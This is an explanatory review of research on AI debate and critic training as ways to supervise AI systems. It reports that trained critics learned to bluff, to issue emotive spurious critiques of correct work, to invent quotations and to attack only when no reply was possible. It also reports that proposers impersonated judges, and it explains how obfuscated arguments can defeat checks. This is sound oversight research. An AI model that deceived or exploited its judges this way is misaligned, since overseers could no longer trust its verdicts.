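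After the debate, people were still only a little more accurate than a coin toss. In a separate group of 80 people who heard a single consultant, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. Because the debate group started ten points lower, its final accuracy was only about nine points higher, a difference that can't be distinguished from chance with groups of this size (own calculation). The evidence that debate changed minds in the right direction is therefore stronger than the evidence that it left people better informed than consultancy did. Combining the votes of three people, each weighted by the person's confidence after the debate, raised accuracy to 65.3%.

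The paper's title also makes the AI judges sound worse than they were. All the proprietary models ended up far more accurate than the people, probably because the models had already learned many of the facts in training. They had little room to improve, and a debate could easily lead them to abandon a correct answer.

To create more room for improvement, Carro and colleagues instructed models to hold a false general belief, such as that nobody has ever built a supersonic aircraft. Over the debate, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. Accuracy among people who really held such beliefs rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, but with only 45 people the change wasn't statistically significant. The models' instruction was to answer from the assigned viewpoint but revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that kept the false belief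 may have been following the first part of that instruction, so its result is weak evidence of how it would treat a belief of its own.

### Can AI judges stand in for people?

Carro and colleagues collected 507 decisions from people and more than 75,000 from AI models, which are tempting substitutes for human judges because they cost less. Whether debate helped depended on which model was the judge. A researcher who had used only GPT-5.2 would have reached the opposite conclusion from one who had used only Gemma.

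Matching people's average accuracy isn't enough either. In the COVID-19 debates, GPT-4o judged 69.8% of claims correctly and people 70.1%, but on the same debates the two agreed only 67.9% of the time. Two judges with those accuracies and unrelated mistakes would agree about 58% of the time (own calculation), so GPT-4o shared some of the people's errors but was a poor guide to which arguments would fool them.

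Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the age, education, politics and COVID-19 beliefs of each human judge to make the match closer. Its accuracy rose to 78.5% when the debaters also knew this profile, but its agreement with people in debates stayed about the same, at 66.1%. Rahman and colleagues see promise in such judges as supervisors, and the accuracy supports that. But a researcher who used them to simulate people would have overestimated human accuracy by eight points. The debaters were copies of GPT-4o too, which may have made their arguments unusually easy for this judge to follow.

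A developer who plans to rely on human supervisors therefore has to test people, at least on a sample. Likewise, most training uses an AI judge, and evidence that debate helps people doesn't show that it will help that judge. In either case, the developer can compare the critic's verdicts with those the judge reaches alone, using answers already known to be right or wrong. The cases where the critic is wrong matter most, because a judge that checks the critic and one that copies it can give identical verdicts whenever the critic is right.

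## What do critics learn when they are rewarded for convincing a judge?

A critic rewarded for convincing a judge learns to attack almost every answer, including correct ones. Some of its criticisms are sound and others are bluffs, and how often it bluffs depends largely on how easily bluffs fool the judge. The proposer can still improve. The evidence comes mostly from mathematics, programming and puzzles, where researchers can use known answers to identify the judge's mistakes.

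An early result showed little sign of this problem. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes debates over questions about short stories the judge couldn't read. One debater defended the correct answer and the other the most tempting wrong one. Training the debaters to win made the judge more accurate, while training consultants, which argue without an opponent, did not. However, the set-up checked the debaters' quotations against the story, so part of each argument was verified.

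### Critics that condemned every solution

A 2026 experiment on the harder problems in MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems, had no such check. Qwen3-30B-A3B played both proposer and critic, and the verdict of a much weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, determined the reward. In the short version, the proposer wrote a solution and the critic replied once. In the long version, the proposer then answered the critique and the critic made a final statement.

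Both versions raised the proposer's accuracy on new problems more than consultancy did, though less than training on the reference answers. In the long version, however, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions.

The critic learned to condemn solutions in harsh, emotive language whether or not they contained an error, which the researchers call spurious critiques. In the long version, it also learned to call a solution correct at first and attack it only in its final statement, when the proposer could no longer reply. With Qwen itself as the judge, wrongful rejections increased more slowly. Qwen could already classify solutions almost perfectly at the start, and with this judge the proposer reached similar accuracy under the different training methods.

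The researchers blame two features of the game. The critic gains reward whenever the judge rejects a solution, so it has no reason to be honest about a correct one. It also speaks last in both versions. They suggest having both sides make their final statements at the same time, or heavily penalising the critic if the proposer can show that a critique is spurious.

The penalty again raises the problem of who checks the critiques. If the same judge decides whether a critique was spurious, the proposer gains by calling every critique spurious. Suppose the judge upholds 70% of genuine critiques and 40% of spurious ones, and the critic can stay silent for a reward of zero. Under the formula for a fallible checker, the penalty must then be between about 0.7 and 2.3 times the reward to deter spurious critiques without also deterring genuine ones (own calculation).

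The researchers present these results as an illustration. The main comparison comes from a single random seed, they had refined the debate prompts more than the consultancy prompts, and they hadn't tested a critic that stayed fixed. The evidence for the ranking of the training methods is therefore weak. The spurious critiques are harder to dismiss because they appeared with both judges.

### A judge that stayed useful for longer

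Kenton and colleagues got a better result in August 2026. They trained one model, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, as both proposer and critic on problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed throughout and could solve about 67% of the held-out problems itself. The trained model started slightly below that level and soon exceeded it.

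The critic replies once to each of the proposer's solutions, and both can reason privately before writing. The judge then votes eight times on whether the proposer's final answer is correct. The proposer's reward is the share $r$ of votes for "correct", and the critic's reward is $1-r$.

| Source of the proposer's reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
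| Reference answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the reference answers, a gain of only 2.1 percentage points. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that the critic's lead is real, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. The figures pool three runs without a critic and four with one, while the reference answers had only one run.

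With a critic, accuracy stayed close to its peak as training continued, instead of falling. This matters more than the peak itself, because a developer without reference answers can't see when accuracy peaks and so can't stop training at the right moment.

The critic also kept the judge's verdicts informative for longer. Kenton and colleagues measured this with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 if every verdict is right and 0 if the verdicts have no relation to correctness. Let $C_a$ and $C_r$ be the numbers of correct answers that the judge accepts and rejects, and $W_a$ and $W_r$ the same numbers for wrong answers. Then

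$$\text{MCC}=\frac{C_a W_r-W_a C_r}{\sqrt{(C_a+W_a)(C_a+C_r)(W_r+W_a)(W_r+C_r)}}.$$

Suppose 70 of 100 answers are correct, and the judge accepts 63 of them along with 12 of the 30 wrong ones. Its accuracy is 81% and its MCC is 0.53. If the proposer learns to persuade the judge to accept 69 correct answers and 27 wrong ones, accuracy falls only to 72%, but MCC falls to 0.20 (own calculation). MCC also falls when a critic fools the judge into rejecting correct answers.

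Without a critic, the judge's MCC declined steadily, and its written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 as it checked less and less of the work. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and the judge kept working through the solutions step by step. The proposer still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed, but it no longer impersonated the judge.

Kenton and colleagues matched proposers against critics from slightly earlier and later in training to find out when each side stopped learning. The proposer improved until about 40% of the way through training, and the critic until about 25%. Kenton and colleagues saw no clear sign of the endless cycles that can occur in Agarwal and colleagues' model.

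### Telling the critic to be honest

The critic's usual instructions were to put the truth first, by saying so if the solution was correct and otherwise identifying the one error that changed the answer. In another run, its instructions were to present the strongest possible evidence against the solution. The reward was the same in both cases, and the critic learned the same behaviour. Early in training it often conceded that the solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did.

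The reward explains why. Suppose a correct solution gets 95% of the judge's votes if the critic confirms it and 85% if the critic raises a doubt. Confirming it earns the critic 0.05 and raising a doubt earns 0.15 (own calculation), so the critic triples its reward even though most of the votes still go to the solution.

The trained critic relied on two kinds of objection. It pointed out steps that the proposer had skipped or failed to justify, and it quibbled about the wording of the problem, such as whether it meant real or complex numbers. The quibbles sometimes won a few of the eight votes but rarely a majority.

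In one case, the proposer had to find the minimum value of an expression. It found a lower bound for the variables and assumed that they could reach it. The critic explained in a few sentences that they couldn't, and the judge worked through the algebra and rejected the answer. In another case, the proposer correctly solved a problem about a geometric sequence and tested the special case where the first term is zero. The critic called that test contradictory, but the judge redid the work and dismissed the objection.

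Rewards also overrode instructions to be dishonest. Kenton and colleagues told the proposer to hide a subtle mistake that would lead to a wrong final answer. It obeyed at first, but as training went on it solved the problems properly, reaching about its usual peak accuracy. They consider this a mild test, because a model that has learned to deceive may be harder to correct than one told to deceive.

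### Word limits and the last word

These results depended on keeping critiques short. In preliminary runs without a word limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards longer arguments. Kenton and colleagues then set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced the critic's reward in proportion to how far it went over. Training went similarly under all three limits, although with 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated.

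They think a critic will usually learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains it. A word limit is one restraint, but it also restrains honest critics. A sign error takes one sentence to point out, while a subtle gap in a long derivation may need more than 100 words, so Kenton and colleagues worry that the limit could cause the judge to miss such errors.

A short critique still has the advantage of coming second. The critic can tailor its objection to the solution, while the proposer has to write a solution that will survive a critique it hasn't seen. This is useful in one respect, because it forces the proposer to make its first answer very convincing, and the developers intend to keep only that answer.

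If the proposer can reply, the critic no longer has the last word. To test the effect of a reply, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The critic then relied mainly on bluffs, including invented quotations and false claims that the proposer had misread the problem, and the judge often believed them. When the proposer could reply, the judge's verdicts stayed informative for longer, and the proposer was nearly as accurate as it had been with the stronger judge and no reply.

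The proposer also learned to use emphatic and accusatory language in its replies, but the judge still paid more attention to the mathematics than it had without them. Replies brought no benefit in preliminary runs with the stronger judge, probably because its verdicts were already reliable. Elasky and colleagues also saw no benefit from replies when they did no training.

### Knowing the truth and convincing a judge of it

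A critic may bluff because it cannot tell whether a solution is right. Kenton and colleagues tested this by freezing the proposer and training only the critic, this time with the reference answers. In one version, the critic earned reward for correctly classifying each solution as correct or incorrect. In the other, it earned reward when the judge reached the right verdict after reading its argument, so it had to defend correct solutions as well as attack wrong ones.

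The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well, including ones from problems it hadn't trained on, but it learned to convince the judge only slowly. Its ability to recognise many errors was therefore not enough to change the judge's verdicts. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may have stuck too firmly to its initial assessment, but they haven't tested which explanation is right.

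A judge that rarely follows the critic would slow the critic's learning, because the reward would rise only slightly as the critic improved. Suppose the judge is right 80% of the time by itself and follows the critic's view in one case out of five. A critic that is right 60% of the time then earns 0.76 on average, and one that is always right earns 0.84. If the reward depended on the critic's own classification, the same improvement would raise it from 0.6 to 1 (own calculation). The reward from the judge still reflects the critic's accuracy, but it rises by only a fifth as much.

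Debate usually rewards the critic for convincing the judge that a solution is wrong, even if the solution is right. Persuading the judge is easier to learn than finding real errors, since the critic can exploit any weakness in the judge that leads to rejections. Using a checker to verify errors avoids these problems, because a critic that has found a real error doesn't need to persuade anyone.

### Does the critic need training at all?

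Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies how to supervise AI systems, approached the question in 2026 without training any models. It used best-of-$n$ selection, in which a model writes many answers and a procedure draws $n$ of them at random and keeps the one with the highest score. Raising $n$ roughly imitates training, because it makes high-scoring answers more likely. In a pool of $N$ answers, the one ranked $k$th from the bottom is the winner with probability

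$$\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^{n}-\left(\frac{k-1}{N}\right)^{n}.$$

With 50 answers in the pool, the judge's favourite has a 2% chance of being selected when $n=1$ and an 18% chance when $n=10$ (own calculation).

The 28 questions were programming problems, visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-1 and theorems to prove in Lean. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of every solution and 20 replies to every critique, which came to more than 50,000 texts per question and cost about $500. Qwen3.6-35B, the weaker judge, estimated the probability that each solution was correct. The researchers could then strengthen either side separately, by picking solutions that the judge rated more likely to be correct or critiques that lowered its estimate.

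On the programming problems, picking solutions by the judge's score alone raised the judge's approval but lowered the share of solutions that were correct. Adding a critic removed this effect. But choosing the most damaging of ten critiques instead of an ordinary one barely changed the proposer's accuracy in any of the three subjects. Letting the proposer reply raised accuracy on programs and puzzles but lowered it on Lean proofs, where giving the proposer more time to think worked better than debate.

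A follow-up found a likely reason why stronger critiques had a weak effect. Averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques raised accuracy a lot. Picking the most damaging of the same number of critiques added little, except on programs when the proposer could reply. Much of the benefit may therefore come from giving the judge several chances to notice a problem.

Stronger critiques did help on some individual questions, usually because they contained a numerical counterexample. On one question, a program used a formula for the average number of random moves needed to visit every point in a network. The critics tried it on three points in a row, starting in the middle, where the formula gives 6. An ordinary critique also calculated 6 and concluded that the formula happened to work there, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. A stronger critique calculated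 4 and said the formula was wrong, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

The right number is 5, because the first move reaches one end and crossing to the other takes four more moves on average (own calculation). The stronger critique therefore used a false claim to persuade the judge of the correct verdict. DeepSeekMath-V2's meta-verification was designed to catch errors like this, but a judge that only decides whether the program works can reward them.

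Best-of-$n$ selects from answers that the model already writes, one question at a time, so unlike training, it can't give the proposer a new habit that works on every question. Such habits may carry over easily to new problems. When Kenton and colleagues trained on a fifth of their data, the results suggested that learning to convince a judge generalises more readily than learning mathematics does.

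This may be why fixed critics were no better than having no critic in their preliminary training runs. Over thousands of updates, a proposer can learn what a fixed critic misses, as seems to have happened in *RLAC*'s biography experiments. Arcadia Alignment says it can't tell from its data whether strengthening the critic is useful, because the estimates become noisier as selection becomes stricter.

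### Why the experiments disagree

| | Qwen experiment | Kenton and colleagues | Arcadia Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Competition mathematics | Competition mathematics | Programs, puzzles and Lean proofs |
| Method | Training | Training | Best-of-$n$ selection |
| Length of critique | Up to 768 tokens | Up to 50, 100 or 150 words | One to three paragraphs |
| Proposer's accuracy, compared with no critic | Higher with the weaker judge | Higher peak and no later collapse | Generally higher |
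| Judge during training | Rejected more and more correct answers | Verdicts stayed informative for longer | No training |
| Fixed critic | Not tested | No better than no critic | About as good as a strengthened one |

Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference between the two training experiments mainly to how difficult the tasks were for each model. Qwen could already solve most of its problems and judge most solutions correctly. They think this is why the other experiment's researchers handicapped it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens, a few hundred words. Kenton and colleagues' own model had more to learn in both roles.

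Easy problems could well encourage spurious critiques. If 95% of solutions are correct, a critic that wins only when it finds a real error can earn at most 0.05 per solution on average. If 65% are correct, it can earn up to 0.35 (own calculation). The fewer real errors there are, the more of the critic's possible reward must come from getting correct answers rejected. The same would happen on difficult problems once the proposer became good at them.

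But difficulty can't be the whole explanation. Kenton and colleagues' critic also overwhelmed the judge when it could write at length, and it started bluffing when they weakened the judge. The Qwen experiment allowed longer critiques and used a weak judge in its main runs. Either difference might matter as much as the choice of problems, but no experiment has varied them one at a time to separate their effects.

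In both training experiments, the critics ended up objecting to correct solutions. The experiments differed most in how often the judge believed the critics.

### How a proposer can improve against a dishonest critic

A proposer can keep learning as long as correct answers survive more often than wrong ones, and that can remain true while the judge's verdicts get much worse. Suppose 80% of its answers are correct and a critic learns to attack everything (own calculation):

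| | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference | Share of verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 90% | 50% | 40 points | 82% |
| After | 40% | 10% | 30 points | 50% |

The judge is now no more reliable than a coin toss, but a correct answer is still four times as likely to survive as a wrong one. Training would still favour correct answers, though with a somewhat weaker signal. The paper on the Qwen experiment gives a similar explanation for its proposer's progress. The proposer still gains by giving the best solution it can, even though the judge will probably reject it.

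One test by Kenton and colleagues supports this more directly. They told the critic to defend wrong answers and attack correct ones, and paired it with the weakened judge. The critic kept inventing errors throughout training, and the judge's verdicts were worse than with an ordinary critic, but the proposer's accuracy improved about as much.

This stops working if the critic wins every time, because the difference is then zero. Something close to this probably caused the collapse in the runs without word limits.

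Training can also favour wrong answers when the correct answer is harder to defend. A correct solution may be long and unfamiliar, with many steps to attack, while the wrong one is short and looks natural.

Wrongful rejections can also lead a proposer to say "I don't know", but the mathematics experiments couldn't show this because the proposer always had to give an answer.

Factual claims may be harder still to check, because a judge can test an objection to an equation by redoing the algebra but can't work out a date it doesn't know. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasion to be harder to resist on questions without a clear right answer, but haven't yet tested their method on such questions.

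Finally, a dishonest critic might affect the proposer's answers as well as the reward. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, the proposer and critic are the same model, so training that makes the critic more willing to bluff also changes the proposer. The researchers note that the two roles may interfere with each other's learning. No one has tested whether the bluffing carries over to the answers. Training two separate models would avoid the risk but would take twice the memory.

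## How do these schemes relate to debate and amplification?

A fact-checked critic takes part in a one-move debate, in which it challenges a single claim and a checker immediately decides whether the challenge is correct. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) deals with larger claims that no single check can settle. Two models argue until they disagree about something small enough for a judge to decide.

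### Narrowing a dispute until a judge can settle it

The basic game is zero-sum. Both models see a question and state an answer, then take turns making short statements. The judge then picks the model that gave the most useful true information.

Suppose the proposer claims that an archive of 1,024 letters contains 600 by Marie Curie, but the real number is 590. The critic objects, so the proposer has to say how many are in each half of the archive. The two numbers must add up to 600, so at least one is wrong, and the critic points to it. The proposer then splits that half in the same way. After ten splits, the two sides disagree about a single letter, and the judge reads it. The judge has done ten additions and read one letter out of 1,024 (own calculation). If the proposer had said 590, it could have given the right count at every split, and the critic would have lost wherever it pointed.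 Irving and colleagues describe the same procedure for counting prime numbers, where the judge ends by testing one number.

The claim that Curie won her chemistry prize in 1921 can be checked in an encyclopaedia, so it doesn't need to be split into smaller claims. A verified contradiction is a case like this, where the first challenge already reaches something checkable.

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory to work out how much a judge could learn from longer debates. They replace the judge with an algorithm $H$ that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If one model proposes a solution $x$ to a question $q$ and the other replies with $y$, the judge can settle any question of the form

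$$\exists x\,\forall y\; H(q,x,y)=1,$$

which means that some $x$ survives every possible reply. Training against a fact-checked critic has this form too. The biography is $x$, the accusation is $y$, and $H$ is a checker that returns 1 if the accused claim passes (own comparison).

Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the question, perfect play lets the judge settle every problem in PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. It includes finding the best move in any board game with a limited number of turns.

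The proof assumes that both models have unlimited computing power and that the judge never makes a mistake on the final step. Irving and colleagues treat the proof as an analogy. In practice, their proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they say only experiments can settle.

"AI Safety via Debate" describes an experiment with a judge that recognised handwritten digits from six pixels. When the pixels were chosen at random, the judge was right 59.4% of the time. An honest player and a liar then took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The honest player won on 88.9% of the images when the liar had to name its false digit in advance, but on only 74.4% when the liar could change its claim. The players searched for good moves instead of learning them, so the experiment provides little evidence about training. However, the gap between the two win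 rates suggests a reason to make a critic commit to one exact accusation.

### Stopping the proposer at a single step

The critic in the archive example needs the right count for every part of the archive. A model with unlimited computing power could compute these counts, but a real one might not be able to. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids this problem by making the proposer write out all its working. The critic names one step, and the verifier checks only that step. If the step is correct, the proposer wins; otherwise, the critic wins.

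An honest critic can find a wrong step by redoing the working and comparing the two versions. The scheme is called "doubly-efficient" because the critic needs about as much computing as it takes to solve the problem honestly, even if the liar has unlimited resources, and the verifier needs far less.

A second version allows for human judgements that vary. Suppose the proposer, a model reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, excludes one study as flawed. It must state how likely a person would be to agree, say 75%. The critic can accept this estimate or stop the debate there. If it stops the debate, raters look at that one study, and the proposer wins if close to 75% of them agree that it is flawed.

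The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the working, but it can still be huge. It depends on $K$, a limit on how much small changes in people's judgements can affect the final answer. With $K=1$, the protocol as written would need about 20 million ratings of the disputed step (own calculation). Proofs like this rarely use the smallest possible constants, so a practical version could probably use far fewer ratings, but it would have to tolerate larger errors in the stated probabilities.

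This protocol comes closest of all the debate protocols to rewarding true accusations and penalising false ones. But the penalty is weaker than it looks, because a critic that loses the game by stopping the proposer at a correct step would usually have lost by staying silent too. If silence would win a third of the time, the critic should challenge any step with more than a one-in-three chance of failing the check, and if silence would never win, it should challenge any step that might fail (own derivation).

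Objecting on slight suspicion does no harm in training, where the verifier tests every challenge. After training, however, Brown-Cohen and colleagues would have people trust the proposer's answer unless the critic objects, with no human check. A critic that had learned to object so readily would then block many correct answers, which is a good reason to add a separate penalty for false accusations.

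The protocol also works only if the proposer can write out its whole argument in steps that a person could check. A programmer, for example, would have to document why every line works before anyone asked about it. The proof doesn't cover a judge who is consistently wrong about some questions, which the paper leaves as an open problem.

### When the critic knows something is wrong but not where

Debates that focus on part of an argument avoid all that writing, but Barnes and Christiano described a weakness in them in *Debate update* (2020). They had people debate physics problems, such as how a ball moves on a string. The dishonest side could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could find.

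Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number known to be the product of two primes that nobody has published. A dishonest debater claims that the number has no prime factors, arguing that it has none below some number $X$ and none above $X$. The honest debater knows that at least one of these statements is false, but would have to make progress on factoring the number to say which. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments that depend on factoring. The physics arguments were harder to tell apart from honest ones.

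They also describe how to construct such arguments. The dishonest debater picks a sub-claim that is probably true if its answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if its answer is wrong. It asserts the sub-claim, uses it to support the answer, and repeats. After many repetitions, either its answer is right or it has collected enough plausible false claims to support almost anything, without needing to know which ones are false.

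A rule that rewards the critic only for errors it can locate favours the dishonest side when the critic can tell that a conclusion is wrong but can't find the error. Suppose the proposer adds up 100 entries from old notebooks to estimate how much radium Curie's laboratory purified, and exactly one entry is wrong by enough to ruin the total. The critic can tell that the total is impossible, but not which entry caused the problem. If it picks one at random, with a reward and penalty of 1, it earns $0.01-0.99=-0.98$ on average, so it does better to stay silent, and the proposer gets its full reward for a false conclusion.

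Removing the penalty doesn't help much. The critic will guess, but the false estimate still survives 99% of the time, compared with 100% for an honest one. The proposer therefore gains only 0.01 points by being honest, and even a small bonus for a confident or impressive answer would outweigh that. Random checks would have to cover 95 of the 100 entries to have a 95% chance of finding the error (own calculation).

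A dishonest critic could exploit a scheme that instead rewarded it for saying that there must be an error somewhere, because it could say the same about a sound argument. Whether the argument is flawed or sound, the judge sees a long chain of plausible steps that one side calls reliable and the other says must contain a mistake.

A checker avoids this problem if it can test the conclusion directly. If a reliable source gave the laboratory's total, the critic could refute the estimate without finding the bad entry. Obfuscated arguments are therefore dangerous mainly when no source covers the conclusion, and those are the cases where people most want debate to work.

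Barnes and Christiano had already added several safeguards to their debates. Debaters gave up a small part of their score to choose the next point of dispute, which resembles the fee for every accusation in Agarwal and colleagues' model. They could also state probabilities, which were graded with a proper scoring rule. Without that rule, a debater who claimed 99.99% certainty would win 98% of the time against an honest one who said 98%. These safeguards did not solve the problem of errors that nobody could find.

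### Making the proposer find the mistake

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) shifts the choice of which sub-claim to debate from the opponent to the proposer. The proposer still splits its claim into sub-claims, but its opponent, the estimator, only states how likely each one is to be true. The proposer must then pick a sub-claim where it thinks the estimate is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that sub-claim.

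In the notebook example, the estimator can give each of the 100 entries a 99% chance of being right. Those estimates are consistent with exactly one entry being wrong, so they don't support the proposer's total. To win, the proposer would have to show that a particular estimate is inaccurate, but neither side can find the wrong entry, so the estimator wins.

As a result, the protocol rejects even an honest proposer's correct argument if it depends on tiny differences in probability. Suppose all 100 entries are right and the estimator still says 99% for each. Every estimate is too low by only one percentage point, which may be too little to demonstrate. The guarantee for honest proposers therefore covers only "stable" arguments, in which small changes to the probabilities of the sub-claims can't have a large effect on the conclusion. The proposer needs to find one stable way to split its claim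 and be able to solve the resulting parts. Wrong arguments should lose on average whether they are stable or not.

The proof also assumes that the proposer settles on a strategy first and the estimator then finds its best response, which economists call a Stackelberg game. The protection against wrong arguments holds on average over many questions, so it can fail on a particular one. An earlier preprint had an error in its main theorem because of how it defined stability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues published a corrected version in July 2026.

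Guan and Hou tried to train models this way, using multiple-choice questions about long passages. Their main run used a one-billion-parameter model in both roles and had stronger commercial models judge the final sub-claims. The run lasted up to 100 rounds. They trained the estimator with the Brier score every round but updated the proposer only every fifth round, or about 20 times in all (own calculation).

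The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% with no clear improvement. The proposer's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour barely changed during training. Runs with three- and eight-billion-parameter models were just as noisy. In a sample debate, the sub-claims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave nearly everything a probability close to 50% even though it could read the passage.

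The paper's abstract describes models that learned to exploit the estimator, but these measurements suggest that the proposer hardly learned anything. Guan and Hou blame a structural mismatch between the theory's incentives and the way models learn. They also list small models and shallow debates among their limitations, and either alone might explain the failure. They didn't test arguments with deliberately hidden flaws, so it's still unknown whether the protocol prevents obfuscation in practice.

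### How fragile can an argument be?

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a newer, simpler protocol for the same class of stable arguments. The critic can show that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the sub-claims, in which case the proposer loses. Otherwise, the critic picks a sub-claim at random, using carefully chosen probabilities, and the debate continues on that sub-claim.

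Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 published papers support it, and the proposer says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 papers don't support it. A critic that doesn't know where the errors are can pick one of the 66 at random and have about a 26% chance of finding a false sub-claim. If the proposer says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single error could reverse the result, and a random pick might have only a 2% chance of finding it (own calculation).

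The measure of fragility, called fractional block sensitivity, is the smallest total weight

$$\rho=\min\sum_i t_i \quad\text{such that}\quad \sum_{i\in B}t_i\ge 1$$

for every set $B$ of sub-claims whose reversal would reverse the conclusion. The weights $t_i$ can't be negative. The critic picks sub-claim $i$ with probability $t_i/\rho$, so it lands on a false one at least $1/\rho$ of the time. In the example with 66 papers, each of them gets a weight of $1/17$, and $\rho$ is about 3.9.

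If the debate goes through $d$ levels, the critic catches a false claim with probability at least $\rho^{-d}$. With $\rho=4$ and three levels, that is 1 in 64, so about 190 runs give a 95% chance of catching it. Each run ends with at most one human judgement. If every claim had 99 sub-claims, checking the whole tree would take about 970,000 judgements (own calculation).

Li and colleagues prove that honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does, and that this holds for every question, not just on average. They also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can get information about human judgement only by asking questions. When every level has a sensitivity of at least 4, being right 95% of the time takes at least 58 judgements (own calculation).

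This critic must pick a claim each time, and most of its picks may be correct claims. If it could stay silent for a reward of zero, even a small penalty for false accusations would make silence the better choice. With a 1-in-64 chance of success, this happens whenever the penalty exceeds 1/63 of the reward (own derivation). Such a penalty therefore suits critics that can locate the error, but it would deter those that search at random.

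The biography experiments in *RLAC* show why that knowledge matters. Their goal was a text with no errors, so with 34 claims $\rho$ is 34, and a random check finds a lone error 3% of the time. Random checks would be more useful if some errors were allowed. If at least 80 of 100 claims must be correct, a text that fails has at least 21 errors, and a single random check finds one at least 21% of the time (own calculation). Allowing errors isn't an option for long proofs, because every step has to be right.

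### Amplification and the critic as an assistant

In amplification, which Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, AI assistants help a person answer a question instead of arguing against each other. Suppose an editor checks a long biography of Marie Curie by asking AI assistants a question about each chapter and combining their answers. The developer then trains the AI to give the editor's combined answer directly. The improved AI can answer questions about whole books, so next time the editor can ask it to help with a shelf of them.

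If a person splits a question into ten sub-questions, and splits each of those the same way, three rounds produce 1,000 small questions, but she never has to combine more than ten answers at once (own calculation). Irving and colleagues divide the work among three models. One answers questions, another learns from people how to split them, and a third learns how to combine the answers. In the simplest version, all three learn from examples of what a person did.

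Debate and amplification both break large questions into a tree of smaller ones. A debate follows one path through the tree, to the point where the two sides disagree, while amplification builds its answer up from all the branches. In theory, both can solve every problem in PSPACE.

In amplification, a critic can serve as one of the editor's assistants. She might ask it which claim in a chapter is most likely to be wrong, then ask another assistant to look that claim up. Whether the critic has an incentive to mislead her depends on how it is rewarded. Suppose she would accept a correct chapter 90% of the time, and an unfounded doubt from the critic cuts this to 70%. Raising the doubt gains the critic 0.2 points on average if it gets one point when she rejects the chapter, but loses it 0.2 if it gets the point when she reaches the right verdict. On a faulty chapter, a sound objection that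 cuts her acceptance from 60% to 20% gains the critic 0.4 points under either rule (own calculation). Rewarding the critic for right verdicts therefore removes the incentive to attack correct work without reducing the reward for finding real errors.

It is hard to tell whether the critic helped. Kenton and colleagues used reference answers to reward a critic for right verdicts, and it learned only slowly to influence the judge. Without reference answers, a developer could ask the editor to rate the critic's help, but then the critic could learn to seem helpful without being helpful. Irving and colleagues similarly warn about rewarding two debaters for both being honest. If nobody can independently recognise honesty, the models could agree on the same lies.

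The original form of amplification avoids rewarding persuasion by training the critic to match the answer the editor reaches with her assistants. But this doesn't reward the critic for finding errors that the editor and her assistants would miss. If they all give 1921 as the year of Curie's chemistry prize, training will teach the next model the same wrong date. In debate, a debater that could supply the right date would have an incentive to do so.

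In amplification, the editor also has to think of the right sub-questions, or the models have to learn to do so from her. Debate doesn't depend on her for this, because the critic chooses what to dispute. Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing where to go on holiday. In a debate, one model names a destination and the other wins by naming a better one, so two statements can be enough. Amplification would have to work through the options, which takes ten levels if 1,024 destinations are compared in pairs (own calculation).

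One suggestion for narrowing this gap is to train the questioning model to expose inconsistencies in the answers to its sub-questions. Amplification would then include a critic rewarded for finding contradictions in the proposer's answers, though a consistent false story would still get past it.

Recursive reward modelling, which Jan Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, applies a similar idea to ratings. The developer trains a reward model to predict a person's ratings of a simple task, such as checking dates, and uses it to train an assistant. The assistant helps the person rate something harder, such as a biography, and those ratings train the next reward model. The critics that Saunders and colleagues trained to help people find faults in summaries could serve as such assistants. Guan and Hou point out that errors may spread from one level to the next. If the date-checking assistant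 misses a certain kind of mistake, the person will rate biographies containing it too highly, and the model trained to write biographies won't learn to avoid it.

### Rewarding a critic for changing the judge's mind

In Evan Hubinger's market making, from 2020, one model predicts what a judge will believe after hearing all the arguments. The other model earns reward by making statements that move this prediction. Unlike a critic in a zero-sum debate, it has no side to defend, so it can earn reward by attacking a false claim or by supporting a true one that the judge doubts.

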